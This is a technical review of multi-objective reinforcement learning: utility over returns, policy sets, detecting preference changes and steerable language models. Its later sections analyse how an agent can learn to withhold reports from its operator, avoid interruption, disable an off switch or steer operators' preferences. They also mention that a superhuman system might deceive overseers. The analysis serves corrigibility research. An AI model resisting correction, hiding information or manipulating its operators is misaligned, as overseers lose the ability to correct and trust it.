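The agent applies u only once, at the end. A designer can therefore turn the operator's demand into a scalar reward given at the end of the shift only if the state includes whatever that reward depends on. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) cites a result by Skalse and Abate that scalar rewards based only on the current state and action cannot represent most multi-objective and risk-sensitive tasks. For expected utility of returns, adding a running total of the rewards to the state avoids this limit.

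The courier needs to track both totals, even though its condition is only about battery. Suppose it has saved enough battery and can either stop or try to deliver two more parcels, with a 20% chance of falling below 7 units. With 4 parcels delivered, trying is worth 0.8 × 6 = 4.8 and stopping is worth 4, so the courier should try. With 10 delivered, trying is worth 0.8 × 12 = 9.6 and stopping is worth 10, so it should stop.

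With the running totals included in the state, a table for two objectives needs 121 entries for each original state if each total can take 11 values. The agent must also keep track of the time left. It must keep measuring its rewards after training, because it needs the running totals to choose its actions. For example, a courier that collected customers' ratings only during training would not know its total once in service.

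The amount of extra experience needed can be much smaller. A street leads to the same place whatever the robot has already earned, so one recorded transition can update the estimates for all 121 running totals. The running total also doesn't depend on the utility function u, so the recorded transitions remain useful when the operator changes u.

The running total solves the problem only for the expected utility of returns. When the utility depends on the average return, the agent can mix policies from a convex coverage set. Successor features do not help with either criterion in general. Mertens and colleagues explain that a designer can add a non-linear utility of each step as another feature, but the method allows only weighted sums of the features once they have added up over a run.

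### Planning with a guarantee

Tian, Peng and Fain (2022), in *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, showed that even approximately maximising the expected geometric mean of the returns is computationally intractable, including for problems small enough to represent in tables. The geometric mean is a common measure of fairness because it is zero if the return for any objective is zero. Their 2025 algorithm, Reward-Aware Value Iteration, is efficient for smooth utility functions when the number of objectives is small and fixed.

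1. It rounds every possible running total down to a multiple of a small number α.
2. It computes the utility of each rounded total at the end of the run.
3. It works backwards one step at a time, choosing the best action for every combination of state, rounded total and time left.

The guarantee assumes that the reward for a given state and action is always the same, although the next state may be random. It also requires a δ such that changes in the returns that add up to less than δ change the utility by less than ε. With a fine enough α, the algorithm then finds a policy within ε of the best, in time of order

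S²A × (dH²/δ)^d

where S is the number of states, A the number of actions, H the number of steps and d the number of objectives, and each step's rewards lie between 0 and 1. For H = 10 and δ = 1, the second factor is 40,000 with two objectives and 25.6 billion with four.

The courier's demand falls outside the guarantee, because saving 6.99 units instead of 7 can reduce the utility from 4 to 0. Smoothness matters less if the rewards are whole numbers and the planner doesn't discount them, because it can then count the totals exactly, without rounding.

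Peng and colleagues tested the planner on a simulated taxi that serves several queues of passengers, with one objective per queue. With five queues, the planner's geometric mean was 2.31, compared with 1.18 for the best competing method. A policy trained with equal weights scored zero because it left at least one queue unserved. The planner had the highest average in 19 of the 22 combinations of task and utility function.

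One of the three exceptions is hard to reconcile with near-optimal planning. With two queues, the planner scored 5.28 on a measure that can exceed the return of the worse-served queue by at most about 7%, so that queue's return must have been at least 4.9. But when the planner's objective was that return itself, it achieved only 3.0, even though it could have reused its first policy. A method that switched between two fixed policies achieved 4.1. The experiments used coarser rounding than the theorem requires, which may be the reason.

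The planner handles one utility function at a time. If the operator chooses another, the planner can run again with the same model, without new experience. A second algorithm explores to learn the model, but the time and experience it needs may also grow exponentially with the number of objectives.

A prepared set of policies is enough for some non-linear utilities. In *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Siddique, Li and Cao (2025) sort a policy's expected returns from lowest to highest and give the largest weight to the lowest. They state that the best policies for such fairness measures remain in the convex coverage set. This holds if the agent may mix policies, but can fail otherwise. Suppose the only policies earn (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4), and the weights are 0.8 and 0.2. The first two score 2 and the last scores 4, although no weighted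 sum of the unsorted returns selects the last. Mixing the first two equally gives (5, 5), which scores 5.

### Policy sets for a single objective

A utility function can have unknown parameters even if there is only one reward. In *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Vamplew and colleagues propose learning a set of policies for different values of such a parameter and letting the user choose. Besides the mining company's uncertain loss of reputation, they suggest three families:

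- **Attitudes to risk.** The utility is the average of the worst share α of outcomes. With α = 1 it is the ordinary average, and a small α describes a cautious user.
- **Discount rates.** The agent learns a policy for each of several values of γ, so that the user can see how patience affects its behaviour.
- **Satisfaction thresholds.** The utility is −|ω − return|, which falls when the agent collects more than the desired amount ω. This is meant to discourage side effects from excessive optimisation.

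A standard coverage set would help little here. With one objective, only policies with the highest expected return are Pareto-optimal, so the agent could discard every safer or more modest policy.

The proposal comes without experiments, but the mining case is simple enough to work through. For a company that mines a total of x units, the utility is

u = value per unit × x − (p + h) if it breaks its contracts, and value per unit × x otherwise

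where p is the contractual penalty and h is the unknown cost to its reputation. Suppose a unit is worth 1, the contracts require 10 units and p is 2. Ordinary operations always produce 12 units. Exploration produces 30 with probability 0.4 and 4 otherwise, an average of 14.4. Its expected utility is therefore 14.4 − 0.6 × (2 + h) = 13.2 − 0.6h, which is higher than 12 if h is below 2. The managers don't have to estimate h precisely. They only have to judge whether a broken contract would do more than 2 units of damage to the company's reputation.

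The proposal therefore works well here, as long as the agent uses the expected utility of returns. If it applied u to the average return, exploration would seem to produce 14.4 units and never break a contract, so h would have no effect.

The case is also closer to ordinary multi-objective learning than Vamplew and colleagues suggest. The objective can be the breach of contract, which is easy to count, rather than the reputational harm it causes, which they hesitate to use because it is hard to quantify. Only the size of that harm is unknown. The expected utility is a weighted sum of the amount mined and the probability of a breach, so optimistic linear support could find the policies for every h, as long as the learner keeps track of the total mined.

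### Agents with no time to prepare

Deschamps and colleagues consider an agent that is deployed immediately and faces a sequence of utility functions. It knows the current function but not the next one or how many will follow. It can keep only one fixed-size policy network and no record of earlier utility functions. The researchers use the expected utility of returns because different runs may have different utility functions, so a good result in one cannot make up for a bad result in another.

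Conditioning a network on a non-linear utility function is harder than conditioning it on a few weights, because the function can have any shape. Deschamps and colleagues turn it into a mask for the network's parameters:

1. They rescale the returns on each objective to lie between 0 and 1, which requires an estimate of the lowest and highest possible returns.
2. They divide the space of returns into a grid with r cells along each objective and compute the average utility in each cell.
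3. They arrange these averages in the shape of a layer's weight matrix and fill the remaining places with ones.
4. Whenever the network computes an action, it multiplies each parameter of that layer by the corresponding number.

For example, suppose the courier's returns range from 0 to 10, its utility is parcels divided by 10 if it saves at least 7 units of battery and 0 otherwise, and r is 2. The utility averages 0 in the two cells where little battery is saved. It averages 0.15 and 0.45 in the other two, since only three fifths of each lies above the threshold. These four averages switch off two parameters and weaken two others. Similar utility functions produce similar masks and so use many of the same parameters, which should help the network transfer what it has learned.

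A coarse grid can't represent the threshold at 7 precisely, and a fine grid needs too many cells as the number of objectives grows. A layer with 256 × 256 parameters has room for 256 cells per objective when there are two objectives, but only 6 per objective when there are six.

They added the mask to a learning algorithm that maximises the utility of whole runs and receives the running total as an input. They compared it with the unmodified algorithm and two standard methods for reducing forgetting. One penalises changes to parameters that mattered for earlier tasks, and the other switches off a different random part of the network for each task. They trained each agent on a sequence of utility functions, then tested it on a larger set drawn from the same distribution. The table shows each agent's average utility in this test, on a scale from 0 to 1.

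| Environment | Unmodified | Penalty on changes | Random switching | Mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Sea Treasure | 0.420 | not tested | not tested | 0.460 |
| Four Room | 0.514 | 0.584 | 0.638 | 0.768 |
| Minecart | 0.832 | 0.781 | 0.839 | 0.871 |
| Fruit Tree | 0.269 | 0.380 | 0.265 | 0.270 |

The mask helped most in Four Room, where the agent collects three kinds of shapes on its way to a goal. The agent trained on 20 utility functions and was tested on 100. Its final score was nearly 20% above its average during training, so what it had learned for earlier utility functions helped it with later ones. The best possible score is unknown, so we can't tell from these scores how much utility the agent still lost. The mask's advantage in Deep Sea Treasure is small, and the averages have no error margins.

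In Fruit Tree, each of the four agents learned to reach one fruit for the first utility function and kept choosing it for the next 19. Deschamps and colleagues found that the agent with a penalty on changes seemed to do best mainly because the penalty had helped it explore and get stuck at a better fruit. Other terms that delayed commitment to a fruit brought similar improvements.

The usual measures of continual learning did not reveal this failure. Forgetting was 0, but an agent that never changes also scores 0. Forward transfer was about 0.37 for the agent with the penalty on changes and 0.26 for the other three. This measure is the average utility on functions the agent has not yet trained for, so a positive value does not by itself show that the agent has learned something useful for later utility functions. For example, a courier that always follows C would have positive forward transfer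 whenever some later operator found C moderately useful.

A better clue was that the agents' average score on the test functions hardly changed during training. For the unmodified algorithm, the average over training and the final value were both 0.269. Counting how many different fruits an agent chooses across the utility functions would also help.

*Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* says the masking method adapts to changing non-linear preferences without growing the network, but points out that someone still has to supply the current utility function. An operator who can't write one down couldn't use the method.

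### When an objective was missing

A new objective, such as noise, requires more learning than a new utility function over the existing objectives. If the dynamics have not changed, the courier robot's value vectors for parcels and battery are still correct, and each needs only one more entry. The robot can estimate that entry by relabelling its log, if the log contains enough information to calculate noise. Otherwise it has to measure how noisy each stored policy is. Either way, it doesn't have to relearn the policies.

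The stored set may no longer contain the best policy, though. Suppose the third entry measures quietness, and the stored policies have the vectors A = (10, 0, 1), B = (7, 6, 2) and D = (0, 10, 6). With equal weights, D is the best stored policy and scores 5.3. A detour through an industrial estate has the vector (6, 5, 9) and would score 6.7, but the robot discarded it because B was better on both old objectives. The robot has to learn that policy again unless it kept a copy or enough experience to reconstruct it. If its utility function is non-linear, its state also needs a running total for quietness.

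The robot can keep the parts of its dynamics model that still apply. Fu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Retention in Continual Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, study a sequence of tasks with different rewards but the same states and dynamics. Their agent trains a generative model to produce artificial experience resembling that of earlier tasks, and uses this rather than stored data to keep its dynamics model from forgetting those tasks. An extra reward encourages the agent to explore in ways that refresh this knowledge.

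Old rewards can also disappear when a new objective arrives. *Continual Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning via Reward Model Rehearsal* (2024) adds a new output to the agent's network for each new objective and trains a separate model to predict the rewards for every objective so far. When the environment no longer supplies an old reward, the agent trains on the prediction instead. On four benchmarks, this method scored 171% better than the best competing method. The agent still needs a signal that the set of objectives has changed.

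## Recognising a change of preferences and switching policy

A robot that stores the best policy for every weight can still follow the wrong one if it doesn't find out that the operator's priorities have changed. It can learn of the change from weights the operator states, the operator's choices among policies, or feedback on its work.

### Stated weights, choices and feedback

Stated weights work well when they come from a published price. In other cases, Hayes and colleagues consider it hard, if not infeasible, to define a utility function explicitly. Even an operator who states weights sincerely can get the wrong policy, because weights depend on units. An operator who values a parcel as much as a unit of battery wants policy B. But if the software records battery in percentage points, with ten points to a unit, equal weights select D, which delivers nothing. Outcomes also don't change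 in proportion to the weights. Raising w from 0.4 to 0.6 has no effect on the courier, while raising it from 0.66 to 0.67 increases deliveries from 7 to 10.

Choices avoid these problems because the operator compares outcomes, such as 7 parcels and 6 units of battery. If the operator picks B over A and D, then w lies between 4/11 and 2/3, and the robot doesn't need a more precise value. With two objectives, the policies in a convex coverage set can be ordered from one extreme to the other. Each comparison of two neighbours then rules out every policy on one side, so the operator can choose among eleven policies by answering at most four questions.

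With more objectives there is no such order. Hayes and colleagues describe a method by Zintgraf and colleagues that fits a statistical model of the utility function to the user's answers, using the fact that more of any objective is never worse. An agent can also question the user while it is still learning. A traveller, for example, may be able to state a budget and a time limit, but may have to rank actual journeys to show how much comfort and reliability matter. Vamplew and colleagues suggest a consultation or a vote when several people share a system, although this takes time and voting systems have known problems.

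If the operator sees all four Pareto-optimal policies and picks C, the robot should stop treating the utility function as a weighted sum, because no weights would make C the best policy.

With both of these sources, someone has to tell the robot about the change or ask the operator again. Feedback can reveal a change that nobody announced, but it is ambiguous. If A scores 5.0 instead of 8.0, the operator may have lowered w to 0.5, or a closed bridge may have cut deliveries to 6.25. The robot can tell which happened if it also records the return vector, which is (10, 0) if the weights have changed and (6.25, 0) if the environment has.

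### What a wrong estimate costs

An error in the estimated weights matters only if it makes the robot choose a different policy. In each row below, the robot's estimate of w is 0.2 too high.

| True w | Estimated w | Policy followed | Its score | Best score | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.65 | B | 6.45 | 6.45 | 0 |
| 0.65 | 0.85 | A | 6.5 | 6.65 | 0.15 |
| 0.5 | 0.7 | A | 5.0 | 6.5 | 1.5 |
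| 0.2 | 0.4 | B | 6.2 | 8.0 | 1.8 |

In the second row, the true weight is very close to the switching point at 2/3, where A and B score the same, so choosing the wrong one causes only a small loss. In the last two rows, the estimate is on the wrong side of a switching point about 0.16 away from the true weight, and the loss is at least ten times as large.

A general bound follows from the fact that the robot's policy is the best one for the estimated weights. If ŵ is the estimate, V̂ the value vector of the policy the robot follows and V* that of the best policy for the true weights w, then

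regret = w·V* − w·V̂ ≤ (w − ŵ)·(V* − V̂)

With an error of 0.05, the courier loses at most 0.55 per shift, so the robot doesn't need to keep questioning an operator who hesitates between two nearly equal policies.

This reassurance doesn't apply to utility functions with thresholds. Suppose the operator needs at least 7 units of battery, but the robot estimates the requirement as 6. The robot then follows B, and the shift is worthless because B's 6 units fall short of the requirement, whereas C would have scored 4.

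### Inferring hidden weights from rewards

Yang and colleagues tested whether their agent could discover hidden weights when it received only total rewards. The agent had already trained a conditioned network, which stayed fixed during the test. The search works as follows:

1. The agent assumes that the weights come from a bell-shaped distribution, restricted to weights that are not negative and add up to 1.
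2. It draws weights from this distribution, follows the policy for them and observes the total reward.
3. It moves the centre of the distribution towards weights that earned more, using a combination of policy gradient and random search.

In each test of the fruit tree task, only one of the six nutrients counted. After 15 episodes, the agent gave that nutrient a weight of 0.96 for protein, 0.95 for fats, 0.91 for carbohydrates, and 0.75 for both vitamins and minerals.

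In Super Mario, the agent had 100 episodes to find which of five objectives counted. It gave the right objective the largest weight in three of the five tests: 0.53 for moving forward, 0.35 for staying alive and 0.70 for coins. When only time counted, it gave time a weight of 0.22, barely above the 0.20 of an even split, and staying alive 0.25. When only defeating enemies counted, it gave enemies 0.23 and coins 0.39. Yang and colleagues describe the inferred weights as concentrated on the right objectives, but that description fits the fruit tree results much better than the Super Mario results.

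These weights don't measure how much utility the agent lost. The search selects weights that give a high total, and many weights may lead to the same policy. If the courier's true w is 1, estimates of 0.7 and 1.0 both lead to A, so neither loses any utility. The weight of 0.75 on vitamins may therefore have been good enough.

The search may also take more episodes than necessary, since the courier can work out w from the total for a single delivery if it has recorded the reward vector. With six objectives, five runs with sufficiently different returns would be enough, since the last weight follows from the sum. This works only if the agent observes the return vectors or predicts them accurately, and if the totals are free of noise.

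All these tests put the whole weight on one objective, and the agent began its search at the start of a new task. They show that an agent can sometimes find hidden weights, but not that it can notice when those weights change.

### An agent that apologises

People rarely give a robot a numerical score, so *AI apology* (Harland, Dazeley and colleagues, 2023) uses the user's displeasure as a signal instead. After acting, the agent looks for a reaction. If the user is upset, it checks whether it has just caused something the user might object to. If it has, it apologises, names the harm and says which objective it will put first from then on.

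The test took place in a simulated living room, where a robot had to collect rubbish and return home. In both layouts tested, it could not finish this task without displacing a table or running over a cat's tail. The agent trained for 4,000 episodes under eight settings of thresholds, which determine the minimum it seeks on each objective before it maximises any of them. After learning stopped, an apology changed only the thresholds, and therefore which of its learned behaviours the agent chose.

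The users were also simulated. Each user minded the table, the cat, both or neither, and the agent could observe this attitude perfectly. The results table below covers the users who minded something. Each of them was tested over 800 episodes, with ten episodes in each of ten trials from each of eight starting settings. The accuracy figures exclude settings from which the agent never apologised.

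| Layout | User minds | Accuracy, by starting setting | Apologies |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Table | 90–95% | 345 |
| A | Cat | 8–29% | 86 |
| A | Both | 10–59% | 345 |
| B | Table | 90–100% | 12 |
| B | Cat | 94–100% | 78 |
| B | Both | 99–100% | 800 |

The agent adapted best to the user in layout B who minded only if the cat was disturbed. For six of the eight starting settings, it went from always disturbing the cat to never disturbing it, usually after a single apology per trial. It displaced the table instead, which this user didn't mind.

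The user who minded both received an apology in every episode. The agent correctly identified the cat as the problem but kept disturbing it because its rule put the table first, so accurate recognition doesn't guarantee better behaviour.

In layout A, the agent often protected the table by giving up its task. From four of the starting settings, the share of episodes with the table in place rose by 0.7 to 0.9, while the share with the rubbish collected fell by 0.7. The agent could have collected the rubbish and spared the table by taking a longer route, but it had never learned that route. Harland and colleagues regard giving up the task as desirable when any harm would be serious. For a user who only wants the table left alone, it shows that the stored set of policies was incomplete.

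The agent also ignores useful evidence because it learns only from negative reactions. For example, if the user stays calm while the table is out of place, the table is probably not what upsets them.

A later proposal, *Adaptive Alignment* (Harland, Vamplew and colleagues, 2024), outlines how an agent could use facial expressions and other informal signals. The agent would start with a default policy for a new user, store a profile for each familiar one and reselect its policy after each interaction. One option is to move only to a neighbouring policy on the Pareto front, which may look more stable to the user but adapts slowly to large changes. For example, if w falls from 0.8 to 0.2, the courier would move from A to B first and score 1.8 points less on a shift than if it had gone straight to D.

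The proposal includes no experiments. One of its formulas adjusts the preferences according to the strength of the reaction and the gap between the observed return and an ideal return for each objective, but those ideal returns are close to what the agent is trying to find out. Harland and colleagues also concede that such an agent stays "one step behind", because it corrects itself only after doing something unwelcome.

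No study with human participants seems to have tested the whole cycle of noticing displeasure and switching policy. The user studies cited in *AI apology* found that apologies can reduce the social damage from a robot's mistake, especially if the robot seems sociable, but they used simulated AI agents that didn't generate their own apologies. Harland, Dazeley and colleagues (2024) later reviewed research on AI apology, starting from the role of apologies between people after a breach of trust. The *AI Apology* project page from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, describes plans to build and evaluate an apologising agent for tasks that people and machines do together, but gives no results.

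### Switching in the middle of a run

An agent that recognises a change immediately may still be too late to achieve the best outcome. On the route where fast driving earns 7 parcels in the morning and 3 in the afternoon, slow driving saves 4 units of battery and then 6. The robot drives slowly all morning because w = 0.2, and at noon the operator raises w to 0.8. Under the new weight, following policy A from the start would have scored 8.0. The best the robot can do now is drive fast in the afternoon and finish with (3, 4), which scores 3.2. Continuing slowly would score 2.0, so switching gains 1.2 points but leaves the robot 4.8 points short of policy A.

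An agent that expects changes can avoid some of these losses by keeping its options open. Suppose the courier must choose a district for the afternoon. In the north it can deliver 6 parcels but save no battery. In the centre it can decide later whether to deliver 5 parcels or save 5 units of battery. At w = 0.8, the north is worth 4.8 and the centre 4.0, so a policy learned for fixed weights goes north. But if there is an even chance that w will drop to 0.2 after the courier has chosen, the north is worth only 3.0 on average, while the centre is still worth 4.0. A coverage set that contains the best policy for each fixed weight can therefore lack the best policy for an operator whose preferences may change.

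Switching itself can also be costly, as when a government cancels military orders. Hayes and colleagues conclude that a solution must keep the policy optimal during the transition as well. The planners therefore need value vectors for situations such as having a half-built submarine.

Whether a switch is worthwhile then depends on how long the new preferences will last. If reconfiguring the courier loses 6 points and B scores 1.5 points more per shift than A, the switch is worthwhile only if the new weights last for more than four shifts. If they have an even chance of reverting after each shift, they last for two shifts on average, and the robot should stay with A. Noisy estimates also do more harm when switching loses points. Near w = 2/3, alternating between A and B adds almost no regret from the choice of policy, but the robot loses points with each switch.

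### The review-and-adjust cycle

In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew and colleagues describe policy switching as part of a longer cycle. The agent learns a set of policies, someone selects one, the agent executes it and an overseer reviews the outcome. An incident or a regular inspection can trigger a review, which may lead to a different policy, more training or a change to the system itself.

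The overseer has to know whether the agent needs more training or a different policy. Hayes and colleagues give the example of a robot that breaks a vase. An agent with a single reward can report only that swerving would have lowered its value by 3.451, whereas a multi-objective agent can report that swerving would almost certainly have saved the vase but raised the risk of hitting a dog by 0.5%. If the overseer thinks the robot has overestimated that risk, they should order more training. If they accept the estimate but consider the risk worth taking, they should select another policy.

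Vamplew and colleagues also want the agent to recognise when it is too uncertain about the right trade-off, and then to leave the decision to a responsible person or shut down safely. In their example, a parrot gets loose in an automated factory whose control system has never had to weigh an animal's safety against production. If the parrot flies straight into the production line, the system has to act at once and report its decision for later review.

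They acknowledge that this oversight may fail for an AI system with superhuman intelligence, which might deceive its overseers or behave in ways too complex for people to understand. They still think it is better to attempt oversight than not, and they expect a multi-objective system to be more transparent, though they don't claim that it would necessarily be manageable. Their scheme also allows the AI system to act as its own overseer, which means a system with a reason to deceive could be reviewing itself.

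### Incentives to influence a change

An agent that can switch policies may still have a reason to prevent or influence the switch, depending on how it learned its values. Vector Q-learning and envelope Q-learning both score immediate and later rewards with the same preference weights w. The agent therefore values every action as if the operator's preferences will never change, and gives an action no credit for influencing them.

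Suppose the courier can withhold its battery report, in which case the operator will leave w at 0.8. With fixed-weight values, going north is worth 4.8 whether or not the courier reports, so it will report if withholding reduces its reward at all. An agent that learns from the total rewards it actually receives learns to withhold the report, because going north and withholding brings 4.8, while going north and reporting brings 3.0 on average and going to the centre and reporting brings 4.0.

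An agent of this second kind may also try to change preferences that are hard to satisfy. The courier's best score is 10 when w is 0 or 1 but only about 6.4 at w = 4/11, so it would score higher if it persuaded the operator to care about only one objective.

The error that sends the fixed-weight robot north also removes its reason to interfere. A planner might avoid both the error and the incentive to interfere by treating the chance of a change as independent of the robot's actions. It would then choose the centre and still gain nothing by withholding the report. But the designer would have to supply that probability, and the planner would have to ignore evidence that the robot can affect it.

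#### Interruptions and off-policy learning

Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely interruptible agents*, studied a related problem, in which a person sometimes overrides a learning agent. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement, *New paper safely interruptible agents* (2016), explains that an agent that expects rewards from the actions it was about to take may learn to avoid interruptions.

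*Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) restates the definition of safe interruptibility. At each step, an interruption policy may replace the agent's own action, with a probability that can approach 1 over time. Learning is safely interruptible if the policy the agent learns is still optimal in the long run when the interruptions are removed. Q-learning satisfies this if it explores enough. SARSA doesn't, but Orseau and Armstrong show an easy way to modify it so that it does.

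For example, suppose the courier can either cross a square or take a detour worth 4. Crossing the square gives no immediate reward and leads to a street where the best action is worth 6. Half the time, however, the operator sends the courier back to the depot from that street, which is worth 0. With γ = 0.9, Q-learning values crossing the square at 0.9 × 6 = 5.4, because its target uses the best action even if the operator prevents it. SARSA uses the action that follows, so its estimate averages 2.7. SARSA therefore learns to take the detour and avoid the operator, but Q-learning does not.

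A change of weights is similar to overriding the robot's actions, since the robot stops following the policy for the old w. The off-policy target for the old w does not depend on this switch. This is only an analogy, because Orseau and Armstrong proved their result for overridden actions, not for changes of utility.

How an agent responds to modified actions depends more on what its update assumes about later actions than on whether the algorithm is labelled "on-policy" or "off-policy". *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (2021) shows that one way of extending SARSA to modified actions leads to the same long-run behaviour as Q-learning, while another on-policy method, evolution strategies, behaves differently from both.

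#### When the indifference fails

The argument from fixed weights fails in several situations:

- **Returns that span a change.** PPO and many other methods learn from the rewards of a whole stretch of experience. If each reward counts at the weights in force at the time, the agent gets credit for influencing those weights. Rescoring all the rewards with the old w isn't enough, because the later actions still come from the new policy, which does worse under the old w.
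- **Weights as part of the state.** If the target for a step uses the weights recorded at the next step, the agent learns which actions lead to favourable weights. In the code, this may differ from the safe version by a single variable.
- **Selection by total score.** Designers who train many agents and keep the one with the highest total across several changes may select one that influences its users, even if each agent learned with fixed weights.
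- **Physical effects.** If the operator changes the weights by carrying the robot back to the depot, the lost deliveries appear in the recorded transitions, and even Q-learning can learn to avoid the operator.

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) illustrates the problem of physical effects using an off switch that forces the agent to stay where it is. If the agent gets zero return when switched off, it gains by disabling the switch when it expects a positive return and by triggering it when it expects a negative one. Q-learning is indifferent to interruption when the person overrides the agent's action instead.

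When a return spans a change of preferences, the designer can cut it off at the change and fill in the rest with the value expected under the old weights. Yudkowsky (2017), in *Interruptibility*, summarises a similar approach by Orseau and Armstrong, in which the agent updates after an interruption as if it had received exactly the reward it expected.

### Objections from research on corrigibility

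An advanced agent is corrigible if it lets its creators correct what they see as mistakes in its design. Yudkowsky treats interruptibility, the requirement that an agent not learn from past interruptions to avoid future ones, as only one part of corrigibility. An agent that can reason about its future may try to avoid interruptions without having experienced any. Suppose a planner with w = 0.8 predicts that the operator will change the weights tomorrow and that the robot will then follow B. B scores 6.8 and A scores 8.0 under today's weights, so the planner would give up as much as 1.2 per shift to prevent the change. The fixed-weight learner doesn't reach this conclusion only because it calculates as if it will always follow its present policy. It would lose this protection if it modelled its own future more accurately.

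Orseau and Armstrong's result extends beyond simple learners to ideal agents, which no real computer could run. They show that even these agents can be made safely interruptible in deterministic environments. But designers have to build this property in, and the result covers only interruptions, not every way an agent might influence its users.

An indifferent agent also has no reason to protect the operator's ability to change the weights. If the fastest route passes through an area without radio reception, the courier will take it, and the operator's new instructions won't arrive. The designer could add staying in contact as another objective, but would then have to prevent the user from weighting it too low. Otherwise, under some settings, the courier would give up contact to deliver more parcels.

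## Language models whose trade-offs can be changed after training

A language model writes a response one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. The state is the prompt plus the response so far, and the action is the next token. Developers first train the model to predict text and then fine-tune it with rewards. These rewards usually come from reward models, which are networks trained on human comparisons to score responses for qualities such as helpfulness or harmlessness. If the developers add the scores with fixed weights, every user gets the same trade-off.

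Training a separate model for each set of weights would avoid this, but *Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO* (Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) calls it infeasible because the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of objectives. Storage is a smaller problem than training, because developers can freeze the original model and train only an adapter, a small set of extra parameters for its layers. In *Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters* (Karouzos and Aletras, 2026), each adapter for a model with 9 billion parameters had only 6.6 million, but training it required 32,000 generated responses. With four objectives and weights in steps of 0.1, training all 286 adapters would require about 9 million responses.

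### Interpolating parameters

Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, fine-tune one model for each reward, all from the same starting model, and then average their parameters:

θ(λ) = λ₁θ₁ + λ₂θ₂ + …, where the λs are not negative and add up to 1

If a parameter is 2.0 in the helpful model and 1.0 in the harmless one, λ = (0.7, 0.3) makes it 1.7 in the combined model, which takes no more compute to run than either original.

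A network's output is not a linear function of its parameters, so averaging two good networks could easily produce a bad one. Rame and colleagues rely on two hypotheses: that the averaged model earns at least the average of the two models' scores on every reward, and that the averaged models form a Pareto coverage set. Both hypotheses depend on fine-tuning that stays close to a shared starting point, and the first fails for networks trained from scratch.

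The second hypothesis is much stronger than the first. Suppose a model has only two parameters, x and y, and two penalties to keep low:

penalty 1 = 4x² + y²

penalty 2 = (x − 1)² + 4(y − 1)²

The specialists are at (0, 0) and (1, 1), and each has a penalty of 0 on its own objective and 5 on the other. Their midpoint, (0.5, 0.5), has a penalty of 1.25 on both objectives, half the specialists' average of 2.5, so the first hypothesis holds. But a model trained directly for equal weights would reach (0.2, 0.8), with a penalty of 0.8 on both. That point isn't on the line between the specialists, so no λ produces it. Rame and colleagues prove that both hypotheses hold approximately for quadratic rewards of this kind, with a bound on the loss.

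The researchers fine-tuned LLaMA-7B to summarise text, with one reward model for completeness and another for factuality. They measured the area between each method's front and an ideal point, so lower is better. On news articles, interpolation scored 0.367 and a series of separately trained models scored 0.340. On Reddit posts, interpolation did slightly better, scoring 1.176 against 1.186. Interpolation also had the better front in image generation, but a simulated walking robot trained for the average of two rewards did slightly better than the interpolated ones. These early results support interpolation as an approximation that takes little compute, but they don't establish that it finds the whole front.

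### Training one model for many weights

Conditional Language Policy, which Wang and colleagues introduced in 2024, also combines parameters, but trains them together. At each step, the algorithm draws weights w, builds the model for those weights and rewards its responses accordingly. Leaving out the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model, it maximises the average over prompts x and weights w of

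w₁R₁(x, y) + w₂R₂(x, y) + …, where the model with parameters θ₀ + w₁Δ₁ + w₂Δ₂ + … writes the response y

Here θ₀ contains the shared parameters, and each Δ contains the parameters for one objective. In the two-parameter example, joint training can move the endpoints of the line to (−0.1, 0.1) and (0.9, 1.1). Each endpoint then has a penalty of 0.05 on its own objective, but the midpoint's penalties fall from 1.25 to 1.0. This trade-off is worthwhile if users want balanced answers as often as extreme ones.

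The weights can also go into the prompt, as an instruction such as "Helpfulness: 0.8, Harmlessness: 0.2". Gupta and colleagues train a model to follow such instructions in four steps:

1. They draw random weights and write them before the user's prompt.
2. The model writes two responses.
3. A reward model for each objective scores both responses, and the weighted sums decide which is better.
4. An update raises the probability of the better response relative to the worse one.

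The update uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that learns from pairs of responses:

loss = −log σ(β log[π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)] − β log[π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻)])

where y⁺ is the better response, y⁻ the worse one, π the model in training, π₀ the starting model and β a constant. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss falls as π favours y⁺ over y⁻ more strongly than π₀ did.

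Suppose one response scores 0.9 on helpfulness and 0.4 on harmlessness, and another scores 0.5 and 0.9. The first is better if the weight on helpfulness is above 5/9, and the second is better if it is below. The same pair can therefore train the model for any weights, much as a transition with a vector reward could. Importance weighting would be a poor way to reuse old responses because its variance grows with the number of tokens, and a response can contain hundreds.

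Gupta and colleagues still generate new pairs throughout training, because DPO on a fixed set of comparisons overfits quickly. Other methods can train on fixed data. For example, *HyperDPO*, by Ren, Xiao and colleagues, extends DPO with a hypernetwork (a network that outputs another network's parameters) and trains on datasets labelled for different objectives. The same conditioning mechanisms can also be used for other kinds of preference. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) uses them to vary a model's sensitivity to risk.

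### Combining models while they write

A third approach, multi-objective decoding, leaves the specialists' parameters alone and combines their predictions. To choose the next token, it multiplies the probabilities that the specialists give it, each raised to the power of its weight:

p(token) ∝ p₁(token)^w₁ × p₂(token)^w₂ × …

This follows from the penalty for drifting from the starting model, π₀. With a penalty of strength β, the ideal specialist for reward Rₖ gives a whole response y a probability proportional to π₀(y) × exp(Rₖ(y)/β). Raising two specialists' probabilities to the powers w₁ and w₂, which add up to 1, and multiplying the results gives a probability proportional to π₀(y) × exp((w₁R₁(y) + w₂R₂(y))/β). This is the ideal model for the weighted reward.

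For example, suppose there are only three possible responses:

| Response | Helpful specialist | Harmless specialist | Combined at equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 80% | 2% | 29% |
| Cautious answer | 18% | 18% | 42% |
| Refusal | 2% | 80% | 29% |

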